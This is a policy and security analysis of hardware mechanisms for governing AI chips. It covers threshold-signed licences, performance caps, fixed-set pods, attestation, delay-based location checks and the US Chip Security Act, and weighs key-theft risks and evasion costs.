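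The nonces pose a separate risk to confidentiality. They leave the data centre, and random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a manufacturer or saboteur who had altered the blocks could hide stolen information in the nonces. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes and accepts that it may worry operators who keep their machines off the internet. If that is per chip per renewal, 10,000 chips would send out 100 megabytes each time. That is very little compared with a large AI model but ample for passwords and encryption keys. The 2024 licences avoid the problem, because the owner sends the regulator a list of chip identities that never changes.

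### Splitting the key

Both of Petrie's papers recommend that several parties sign each licence. The chip would store each party's public key and accept a licence only if it had enough valid signatures. Petrie's 2024 paper gives a threshold of two-thirds of the approved regulators as an example. Unlike Clipper, this arrangement never requires anyone to combine the secret keys.

Suppose that five organisations hold keys and any three can issue a licence. If each has a 5% chance of compromise over some period, independently of the others, the chance that a thief obtains at least three keys is

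10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116, or about 0.12%

The first term covers exactly three compromised holders, who can be chosen from five in ten ways. The other two cover four and five. The same sum gives the risk that licences become unavailable. With three of five holders out of action, through fire, sabotage or a political refusal to sign, only two can sign. If each has a 5% chance of being out of action, the result is again 0.12%. Other arrangements favour one risk over the other:

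| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Independence means that the compromise of one holder makes the compromise of another no more likely. This is a strong assumption, because the holders might buy the same model of secure storage device, hire the same contractor or answer to the same government. A 1% chance of a shared flaw that exposes all five keys would raise the chance of theft under the three-of-five rule from 0.12% to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. Using different equipment in different countries would reduce the risk, but adding more holders of the same kind would hardly help.

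Splitting a key is more practical for licensing than it was for escrow because licences come up for renewal on known dates. Under the 2024 design, officials from five organisations could meet a few times a year, sign the next batch of licences on machines that are never connected to a network, and lock the keys away again.

The embedded design gives up much of this advantage. Each block needs a licence for a nonce it has just produced, and Petrie assumes two licences per block per day. With 1,000 blocks in each of a million chips, the issuer would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second. A committee that keeps its keys in a safe could not sign at that rate. A data centre would also need new licences after a power cut before it could do any work. The issuer could sign a whole list of nonces at once, but each block would then need extra circuitry to check that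 its own nonce was on the list, and the data centre would still need new licences after a power cut. The signing keys would therefore probably be kept on computers that run all day. Several organisations could still hold the keys, but each key would be easier to attack than one in a safe.

### Evidence from stolen signing keys

Signing keys do get stolen, even from large companies. In 2023, a group linked to China used a Microsoft key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organisations, according to a 2024 report by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel. The victims included the US Secretary of Commerce, whose department administers the export controls on AI chips. Microsoft could not establish how the group had obtained the key, which dated from 2016. The key should have been out of use by then, but Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after the manual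 procedure contributed to a major outage.

NVIDIA has lost signing keys too. In 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into the company and published two of its code-signing certificates. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some software signed with them, and within days the news site BleepingComputer reported that malware was carrying NVIDIA's signature.

A theft from the computer maker MSI in 2023 is the closest parallel to a hardwired licence key. According to the security firm Binarly, the leaked files included private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's firmware at start-up, and the leak affected more than 100 MSI products. The matching public values are in permanent fuses on the affected machines, so a software update cannot replace them.

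These cases show that large technology companies cannot be relied on to protect a valuable key for the life of a chip. They are weaker evidence about offline keys controlled by a quorum, since none of the three companies is known to have guarded the stolen keys that way. A licensing office would also have more trouble noticing a theft. In the Microsoft case, the State Department spotted unusual access to its own email, but someone with a forged chip licence would use it privately on their own machines, where no victim would see anything unusual. The office might learn of the theft only by inspecting a chip and finding a record of licences it never issued.

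### How long a licence should last

A short licence lets an issuer stop a chip quickly, and a long one lets the owner survive an interruption in the supply. If each licence lasts L days and the owner renews when R days are left, then:

longest outage the owner can always survive = R

longest delay before a refusal to renew stops the chip = R + L

Whatever the licence length, the maximum delay in stopping a chip is longer than the outage its owner is guaranteed to survive. With one-day licences and two days in reserve, the owner can survive a two-day outage, and the issuer can stop the chip within three days. With 30-day licences and 30 days in reserve, the owner can survive a 30-day outage, and the issuer can stop the chip within 60 days.

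The difference between a three-day and a 60-day licence matters for training large models. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak for this kind of work, would complete about 10^24 FLOP in three days and 2 × 10^25 in 60. Those totals are about 1% and 20% of the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold for training runs in the executive order of October 2023.

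Stored licences lengthen the delay further. Under the 2024 design, an owner could collect a year's supply and ignore a later refusal to issue more. Petrie would have regulators issue new licences only after receiving an attestation that the chip had used its old ones. The nonce design limits hoarding more directly, because the issuer can count the licences it has signed and the allowance disappears when the chip next restarts.

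For the embedded blocks, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as backup. This is reasonable for a company training large models, which can afford staff to manage renewals. A hospital with a few chips might prefer licences that last for months, since a missed renewal alone can cause an outage. The issuer could set different lengths for different customers. Stopping the hospital's chips quickly would matter much less, because a few chips cannot train a large model.

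### Foster's plan for a licensing law

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans a bill for next year that may bring licensing before Congress. He described the plan to MIT Technology Review, which published his remarks on 12 November 2026 in *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) summarises that article.

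Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, has wanted this for some time. Before he and his colleagues introduced the Chip Security Act, he told Reuters that he was planning a bill with rules for tracking chips and rules to prevent them from starting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the Act, which eight members of the House introduced on 15 May 2025, was about verifying location. The new plan would bring back the licensing rules.

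He also said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could meet the Act's tracking requirements, which the industry's trade association had called "potentially infeasible". The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Even if his account is accurate, it concerns only tracking, and a lock that has to resist the chip's owner is harder to build than a tool that reports where a cooperative customer's chips are. NVIDIA's public position on licensing is still its 2025 rejection of kill switches, though The Standard reports that the company has recently signalled that it might support legal limits on exports to US adversaries.

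Foster's description leaves the main choices open, including who would sign the licences, how long they would last and whether a chip would check them locally or with a remote server. Checking a licence only when the chip connects would not be enough to make it expire, because the chip could then run for years after the government had changed its mind, unless the licence also limited how much the chip could do.

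## Fixed performance caps that need no keys

A fixed performance cap is a limit on a chip's speed or communication that the manufacturer sets before sale and that no key can lift. Expiring licences require somebody to guard a signing key for as long as the chips are in use, which is unnecessary for capped chips because they need no licence. But nobody can lift the cap later, even for a good reason.

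### How manufacturers limit a chip

Manufacturers already limit chips for commercial reasons. A large AI chip contains many copies of the same processing unit, and some copies usually have defects. NVIDIA's full H100 design has 144 of these units, but the main version has only 132 switched on, so NVIDIA can still sell a chip with a few bad ones. After testing a chip, the factory marks the units that should stay off by burning eFuses, the one-way links that Petrie suggested for recording used licences. The chip's circuits read the fuses each time it starts. A manufacturer can disable working units in the same way. It can also narrow the chip's links to other chips by turning off some of the data lanes or leaving them unconnected.

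A hacker who broke into the manufacturer's computers could not use anything there to speed up a capped chip or stop someone else's chip from working. The cap needs no renewals, so it cannot cause an outage, and it sends no data out of the building. Buyers can measure the chip's speed themselves, although no speed test can prove that its disabled units will stay off. They still have to trust the factory, where a dishonest employee could leave the fuses unburned and ship full-speed chips under the capped chip's name. An owner with laboratory equipment might be able to bypass the fuses, but would have to do so separately for every chip.

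All this assumes that circuits enforce the cap. If firmware enforces it, the firmware-signing key becomes an unlocking key, as with Petrie's firmware lock. In 2010, some owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 graphics card turned on its disabled units by installing firmware from the more expensive 6970. The US export rule of October 2022 covered chips that had a certain data rate or were "programmable to have" it, so a limit that software could remove did not exempt a chip.

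NVIDIA's cryptocurrency-mining limiter was also partly software. In February 2021, when miners were buying up graphics cards meant for games, NVIDIA announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The company said that the driver, firmware and chip checked one another so that nobody could remove the limiter. A month later, it accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit on some cards. In 2022, Lapsus$, the group that stole NVIDIA's signing certificates, demanded that the company remove the limiter altogether, and that May the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Burned fuses would have prevented the accident, because NVIDIA could not have undone them. But they would have slowed games as much as mining, because a fuse limits the chip no matter which program is running.

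### Total processing performance

US export controls rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip works with. Many chips work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the length cancels out this gain. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. At 16 bits, the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, and the H20, a version that NVIDIA made for China, performs 148 trillion:

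H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H100 figure agrees with a former export allowance that treated 1,700 H100s as 26.9 million TPP, as Burga describes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), simplified the calculation. It also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The stricter of its two categories covers chips with at least 4,800 TPP, or with at least 1,600 TPP and a density of at least 5.92. The other covers chips with at least 2,400 TPP and a density of at least 1.6, or with at least 1,600 TPP and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9. It falls in neither category, with a TPP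 just over 1% below the 2,400 threshold.

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on chip sales to China and Macau in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the rate at which they read and write memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2023 threshold.

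Published specifications show how differently NVIDIA limited two of its chips for China:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |

The H20 does far less arithmetic than the H100 but has faster memory, which TPP doesn't measure. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one the chip has to read much of the model from memory. So the H20 is poor for training a model but good for running one. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* explains that NVIDIA designed the chip to fit the limits. The US government restricted it anyway in April 2025, then promised that summer to license sales.

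### Adding capped chips together

Seven H20s have a combined TPP of 16,576, slightly more than one H100. To match 2,000 H100s, a company would need about 13,400 H20s, along with more space, electricity and staff. The cap therefore makes a large project more expensive but does not limit its size. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rest on the assumption that buyers can be stopped from combining weaker chips, but the controls provide no way to stop them.

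A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 does set a limit on the total. It requires an export licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nothing in the chips enforces this legal limit, and the exporter's duty depends on knowing how the customer will use them.

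Regulators first tried to limit how well chips work together by restricting the speed of their links. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 on an early version of the TPP measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which computes as fast as the H100 but has less than half the link speed. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, and the H800 then needed a licence.

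By then Chinese companies had bought many of them. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek claimed results comparable to those of leading closed models. To cope with the slow links, its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and scheduled the work so that data moved while the other units kept computing. Cutting link speed by just over half therefore did not prevent a competitive model. The fixed-set proposals involve cuts to around a hundredth of normal speed, which would be much harder to work around.

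### Fixed sets

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues from January 2024, proposes limiting how many chips can work together. The manufacturer would sell chips in a "fixed set", or pod. Chips in the same pod would exchange data at full speed but could send very little to chips outside it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents such limits as a more targeted alternative to restricting access to chips in general, because small users could still buy fast chips.

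*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 128 chips as an example of a pod large enough to run big models efficiently. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second per chip, the same rate as in the licence example, a pod that runs all year completes

128 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

A single pod would need two years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 and about 60 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. A company could still buy a hundred pods, so the scheme depends on the limit on the speed of the links between pods. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests setting this limit so that a large training run takes about 100 times as long as it would with fast links.

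Whether a fixed set needs keys depends on how the manufacturer builds it. It could wire the chips together in a sealed cabinet with one slow connection to the outside. This would need no keys, but would rely on the owner not to open the cabinet and add cables. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each chip may connect only to the others in its pod. A hardware root of trust protects the list of permitted connections, and chips stop working if they detect changes to their firmware or an extra chip in the pod. For chips to recognise each other reliably, each needs an identity that an impostor cannot copy, which in practice means a secret key inside each chip. Someone who stole one of these keys could impersonate one chip in one pod, which would do much less damage than stealing a licence-signing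 key.

The pairing would also have to work when traffic passes through switches and other equipment from many suppliers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that each chip encrypt everything it sends to other chips, so that only approved partners can read it. This would also protect the model from anyone tapping the cables. The H100 has encryption circuits for traffic to the server's main processor, but the researchers expect that its fast chip-to-chip links would need their own.

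Replacing faulty chips may require a central key. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have about eight such faults a year. Some faulty chips recover after a restart, but an owner might still need to replace several over the pod's life. The manufacturer would need a key to authorise replacements, and a thief with that key could add any number of chips to a pod. The manufacturer could instead build in spare chips and let the pod shrink once they run out, which would avoid a central key but waste hardware. O'Gara and colleagues leave secure replacement as an open question.

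Some designs rely on a central key from the start. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an "adjustable cap", under which a regulator can authorise a larger group. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests requiring explicit permission for each pair of chips to communicate, possibly with signatures from several authorities. Both designs use licences to lift a limit, so a thief who stole the keys could remove it.

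Fixed sets have a weakness that security blocks on every chip do not, because an attacker can join two pods without defeating the control on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could bridge clusters by passing on the results of each round of training. If one bridge per pod were enough, an owner of 100 pods would have to compromise only 100 of 12,800 chips, or less than 1%. This falls short of Rohlf's condition that the cost of an attack should grow with the number of chips, because it would grow with the number of pods instead. Smaller pods would need more bridges but would be less useful to honest customers.

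Nobody sells a chip with these controls, and Ansari counts enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms he reviewed. In December 2024 CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department define security features and exempt chips that had them from new export restrictions. Burga proposed a similar incentive, under which buyers in places suspected of smuggling could use a licence exception to import 1,700 H100-equivalents a year if the chips had approved features, which could include fixed sets, but only 200 if they didn't. The November 2026 rule abolished that exception, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, so Burga's incentive would now need a different legal basis.

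### Training with little communication

A large training run usually divides its chips into groups, and each group trains a copy of the model on different data. After every step the groups average their results, which takes a great deal of communication. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published *DiLoCo*, a method in which each group trains for hundreds of steps before sharing its accumulated changes. In their experiment, eight groups communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and produced a model about as good.

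The saving matters for fixed sets. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If a training step lasts ten seconds and each group sends its results after every step, it needs a connection of

200 ÷ 10 = 20 gigabytes a second

If it sends them every 500 steps, and spreads the transfer over that time, it needs

200 ÷ (500 × 10) = 0.04 gigabytes, or 40 megabytes, a second

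A good office internet connection can carry that. The method still requires each group to hold a whole copy of the model, but a pod can have enough memory for this. With 80 gigabytes per chip, a pod of 128 has about 10,000 gigabytes. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so the pod could fit a model of roughly 600 billion parameters, before counting the memory needed for other data.

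Later work has made the method more practical. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, sends the model in parts while training continues and cuts the required bandwidth about a hundredfold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes from such results that fixed sets may offer modest benefits in the near term but that their value may fall quickly. Research continued with *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) and *Agora* (2026), which concerns training over the internet that anyone can join without permission.

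In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used the approach outside the laboratory to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed, so it is weak evidence about the largest models. In 2025 the company trained INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing and needs little communication between machines, so fixed sets would restrict this kind of training less.

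A regulator could respond with a much tighter limit on what leaves each pod. A pod that generates 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out only 0.4 megabytes a second, a hundredth of what the training example requires. A limit between the two would allow a chatbot but obstruct the training run, at least until better compression closed the gap. It would also inconvenience honest users, since loading a new 200-gigabyte model at 0.4 megabytes a second would take almost six days. The owner would want to load the model from a disk instead, but disks could also carry the training run's data between pods, because the run needs an exchange only every 83 minutes. The limit would therefore have to cover storage as well as network cables.

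### Throttling on command

A chip could instead run at full speed until something triggers a slowdown. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated this on an NVIDIA A100 in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* by restricting parts of the chip's memory system. One target was the L2 cache, which keeps recently used data close to the processing units. Cutting its capacity to an eighth slowed a language model's reading of a prompt by up to 80% but had almost no effect on writing the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed writing, by 80%. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. The extra circuits were negligible in size.

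This is more selective than a permanent cap, but someone or something has to decide when to slow the chip. Ma and colleagues consider a signed command from a trusted authority, which would again require a signing key. A thief with the key could slow every chip that accepted it, so NVIDIA's objection to kill switches applies almost unchanged. The chip's owner could also block the command, as with any remote off switch. Ma and colleagues also consider a detector inside the chip, which would need no outside command but would depend on progress in understanding what AI models are doing. Someone would still have to decide what the detector looks for, and revising it after sale would also require a key.

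### The price of permanence

A cap on arithmetic slows weather forecasting and medical research as much as the training of a language model. Fixed sets hinder small users less, because their work fits in one pod, but they would hinder a climate simulation that needs thousands of connected chips as much as they would a large AI project.

An owner of a capped chip who has a legitimate reason for more speed can only buy another chip. In January 2026, BIS became willing to consider sales of the H200 to China, but the H20s already there stayed at less than a sixth of the H200's processing performance, even though they contain working units that NVIDIA had disabled. If NVIDIA had kept a way to turn those units back on, Chinese owners would have had a strong reason to steal that method.

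Better software also weakens a cap over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, software would make up for the difference between an H20 and an H100 in about 22 months. An owner of H20s could then train a model that once required the same number of H100s, although rivals with faster chips would be training better models by then. The cap would therefore still help keep a country behind its competitors, but it would only delay the country from reaching a particular dangerous capability.

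Progress in hardware has the opposite effect. *Keep the Future Human* warns that a fixed limit on computing power would apply to smaller and smaller clusters as chips improved, and eventually to single processors. A regulator who never changed the limit could end up restricting ordinary computers, but raising it for each new generation would leave the owners of older chips under a cap that no longer served any purpose.

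## Attesting a chip's identity, firmware and location

Remote attestation lets a chip prove certain facts about itself to a distant verifier, such as a government inspector or a cloud customer. Unlike licences and performance caps, which restrict a chip, it leaves the chip running at full speed. It cannot stop anyone from using a smuggled chip, but it can help an inspector notice that the chip is missing.

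### How attestation works

A chip that supports attestation has a device key, a secret number unique to that chip. The manufacturer sets this key at the factory, often by burning it into fuses that only the chip's security circuits can read. Some chips instead generate the key themselves, so the factory never has a copy. Either way, the manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a particular model.

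When the chip starts, it measures its firmware. To measure a piece of firmware is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. The root of trust measures the first piece and then runs it, that piece measures the next, and so on. A common method is to combine the fingerprints in a register that software can add to but never overwrite:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next piece)

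Altered firmware cannot erase its own fingerprint, because the chip records it before the firmware runs. The firmware could misreport the pieces that load after it, but the verifier would still see that the firmware's own fingerprint is wrong. Measurement can also reveal an old version of the firmware with a known flaw, because its fingerprint differs from the current version's. A signature check can miss this, since the manufacturer's signature on the old version is still valid.

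The exchange with the verifier has five steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce and the measurements. It uses the device key, or a second key that the device key has certified.
3. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the signature matches the public key in the chip's certificate.
4. The verifier checks who signed that certificate. Usually a factory key did, and the factory key has its own certificate from a higher key. The chain continues up to the manufacturer's root key, whose public half the verifier already has. The verifier also asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain.
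5. The verifier compares the measurements with the values that the manufacturer publishes for approved firmware.

If all the checks succeed, the verifier learns:

- that the holder of a genuine chip's device key signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce
- the chip's model and individual identity
- which firmware the chip started with, and some of its security settings, such as whether debugging tools can read its memory

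It does not learn:

- where the chip is, who owns it or who is using it
- what the chip is computing, although some designs extend attestation to claims about the computation itself
- whether the approved firmware has flaws or hidden functions, which somebody would have to inspect the code to find
- whether an attacker has taken control of the chip since it started
- anything about a chip that does not reply

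Attestation authenticates a key rather than the chip itself. An owner who extracted the device key could use an ordinary computer to sign reports that appear to come from the chip, with any measurements the owner chose.

### Attestation on current AI chips

NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs support attestation as part of confidential computing, a feature meant for companies that rent GPUs and do not want the data centre's owner to see their data. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor. It requests an attestation report from the GPU, checks it, and sets up a shared encryption key with the GPU. The two then encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU blocks other attempts to read its memory. Because the protected area covers both chips, the customer has to trust the makers of both.

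The H100 therefore already has the device key, measured start-up and certificates that a government verifier would need. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Petrie, who designed the offline licences, said that NVIDIA's own documentation shows the key needed for location tracking is already embedded in its processors.

However, confidential computing is designed to protect a distant customer from a data centre's owner, who would lose business if caught cheating, whereas an export inspector may be dealing with a smuggler. Research published in 2025 and 2026 found that people with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat trusted execution environments from leading makers and, in some cases, forge attestations.

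A smuggler would still have to extract a separate device key from each GPU, because each key identifies only one GPU. The effort needed to cheat would grow with the number of chips, as Rohlf recommended for chip locks. A firmware flaw that exposed the keys without laboratory work would remove that protection.

### The manufacturer's root key

The verifier's trust in every chip depends on the root key at the end of the certificate chain. Anyone who stole this key could issue certificates for chips that do not exist. If a company promised to keep 5,000 GPUs in Malaysia but sent them to China, a few ordinary computers in Malaysia could use forged certificates to answer the verifier on behalf of all 5,000. The root key is a concentrated target because its theft would make every chip's attestation doubtful.

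A thief who stole the root key could not use it to read anyone's data, even years of recorded traffic from a data centre. The root key only signs certificates, and the device keys cannot be worked out from it. In this respect it resembles the certification authority's key that Abelson and colleagues contrasted with an escrow database in 1997.

A forged certificate could expose content in one indirect way. Customers of confidential computing send their data only after checking an attestation, so a dishonest data centre could use the certificate to pose as a protected GPU and receive the data in readable form. It would have to deceive each customer separately and would get only what they sent afterwards. A stolen Clipper unit key, by contrast, would have decrypted old recordings without the victims doing anything.

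The root key is also easier to protect than most of the keys discussed so far. The manufacturer needs it only occasionally, to certify the keys that its factories use, so it can stay offline in a safe. The factory keys are more exposed because they sign a certificate for every chip. In case they are stolen, the manufacturer can keep a list of the public keys of all the chips it has made. A forged certificate would contain a public key that was not on the list. The list doesn't need to be secret, but the manufacturer has to stop intruders from adding to it.

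Recovering from the theft of the root key is simpler than recovering from the theft of a licence-signing key, because verifiers, rather than chips, check the certificates. The manufacturer could create a new root key, issue new certificates for the public keys on its list, and tell verifiers to reject the old ones, all without altering any chips. If the manufacturer lost the root key or its attestation service broke down, chips would keep computing, although confidential-computing customers might be unable to start new work.

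None of this protects a verifier from the manufacturer, which can certify false claims. The US government may accept that risk, since it can inspect NVIDIA's records and prosecute the company for lying. China would have less reason to accept it if the two countries used attestation to verify a treaty, because the certificate chain would end at an American company.

### Estimating location from delay

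An attestation report doesn't show where the chip is, so a location check needs another source of evidence. Satellite navigation is a poor source because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. Most proposals instead involve timing the chip's reply to a "landmark server", a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends a nonce, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures the delay.

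Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies after 20 milliseconds must be within 2,000 km of the server. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A slow network may therefore cast suspicion on an honest owner, but it cannot help a smuggler pass off a distant chip as a nearby one.

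Fibre does not quite set the limit, because radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond. A smuggler who built a chain of radio relays could hide a chip up to half as far away again. A cautious verifier can allow for this by using the higher speed:

| Round-trip time | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
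| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The usefulness of the result depends on geography. If a chip is supposed to be in southern Malaysia, a server in Singapore can check it easily. Mainland China and Hainan are both nearly 2,000 km away or more, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules them out even by radio. But Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, and indirect cable routes, busy network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign could use up most of that. The verifier can subtract the signing time if the manufacturer has measured the chip's minimum signing time.

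*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gives the method's accuracy as about 50 miles (80 km). By the fibre formula, that requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds. This may be possible when the landmark server is in the same city as the chip, but it is not realistic when the nearest one is in another country.

The equipment is cheap. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They estimated that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. Transformer reports that the system might not need new servers, because a demonstration with H100s used servers that Google rents out.

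Each landmark server would probably sign its measurements with its own key, which would be another secret to protect. Anyone who stole that key could falsely report that a chip in China had replied from near the server, but only if the server was supposed to check that chip. An inspector could further limit the damage by requiring measurements from two servers under separate control.

The check would still miss some evasion. An owner who had extracted a chip's device key could leave a small computer in Malaysia to sign replies while the chip worked in China. A chip can also move between checks. If a chip never replies, the verifier knows that something is wrong but not what, since the chip may be broken, switched off or in a data centre with no outside connection. The check also can't identify who is using a chip, so it wouldn't detect Chinese companies renting GPUs abroad, as some already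 do.

### The Chip Security Act

These checks may soon become part of US law. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, extended the deadline to a year, allowed inspections and company declarations as alternatives, and included a clause on kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement by the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga.

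Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House's annual defence bill in June, sets out the plan in detail. Within a year, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or to any other country that Commerce named. Despite its name, it need not be part of the chip. The amendment lists three acceptable kinds and lets Commerce approve others:

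- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements by an American company that controls the chips, or by another body that Commerce considers reliable, that none are missing
- timed signals between the chip and a landmark server

The company statements that the amendment calls "attestations" are legal declarations and involve no cryptography. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and buyers. It could also waive them, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would require ten more staff at Commerce and cost $12 million through 2031.

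Supporters and opponents both cite the clause on kill switches. Under the amendment, nobody may read the law as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip refuse to work outside an approved area. The same part rules out any duty to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. The clause does not stop Commerce from requiring a kill switch under another law, and a neighbouring clause preserves the department's other powers of enforcement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore overstates the clause's effect when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

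Even so, the bill has become milder. The 2025 draft mentions further study of how to verify what chips are computing and how to change the way illegally acquired chips work. The 2026 amendment mentions neither, but it still orders studies of better mechanisms. These would have to cover whether a mechanism could introduce new vulnerabilities, a central concern of *Keys Under Doormats*, and how much it would cost to defeat the mechanism on a large scale, a central concern for Rohlf.

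The Action Fund also rejects the comparison with Clipper. It argues that Clipper needed new hardware, could expose private conversations and relied on a secret government algorithm, whereas a location check needs only a software update, reveals no data and stays under companies' control. The Action Fund is right about data, but its claim about control is weaker, because the amendment would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and demand the information it needed to do so. That record would be a concentrated target for thieves, who could learn from it how much computing power each foreign customer had and where, but not what the customer did with it.

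### Industry's objections and the cost of the alternatives

Chip companies have opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the Foreign Affairs Committee to have the technology reviewed for feasibility and standardised before it legislated. They also pointed out that many data centres have no outside network connection. In March 2026 the association, which includes NVIDIA, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", a phrase that Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes with approval.

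Location checks now look feasible for customers who cooperate, given the H100 demonstration and NVIDIA's own tracking software. Nobody has shown that the checks work at scale against owners who want to cheat, so it is fairer to call them untested than infeasible. Data centres without a connection could use inspections, which the bill permits. An inspector could also bring a verifier into the building on a laptop and have each chip sign a nonce.

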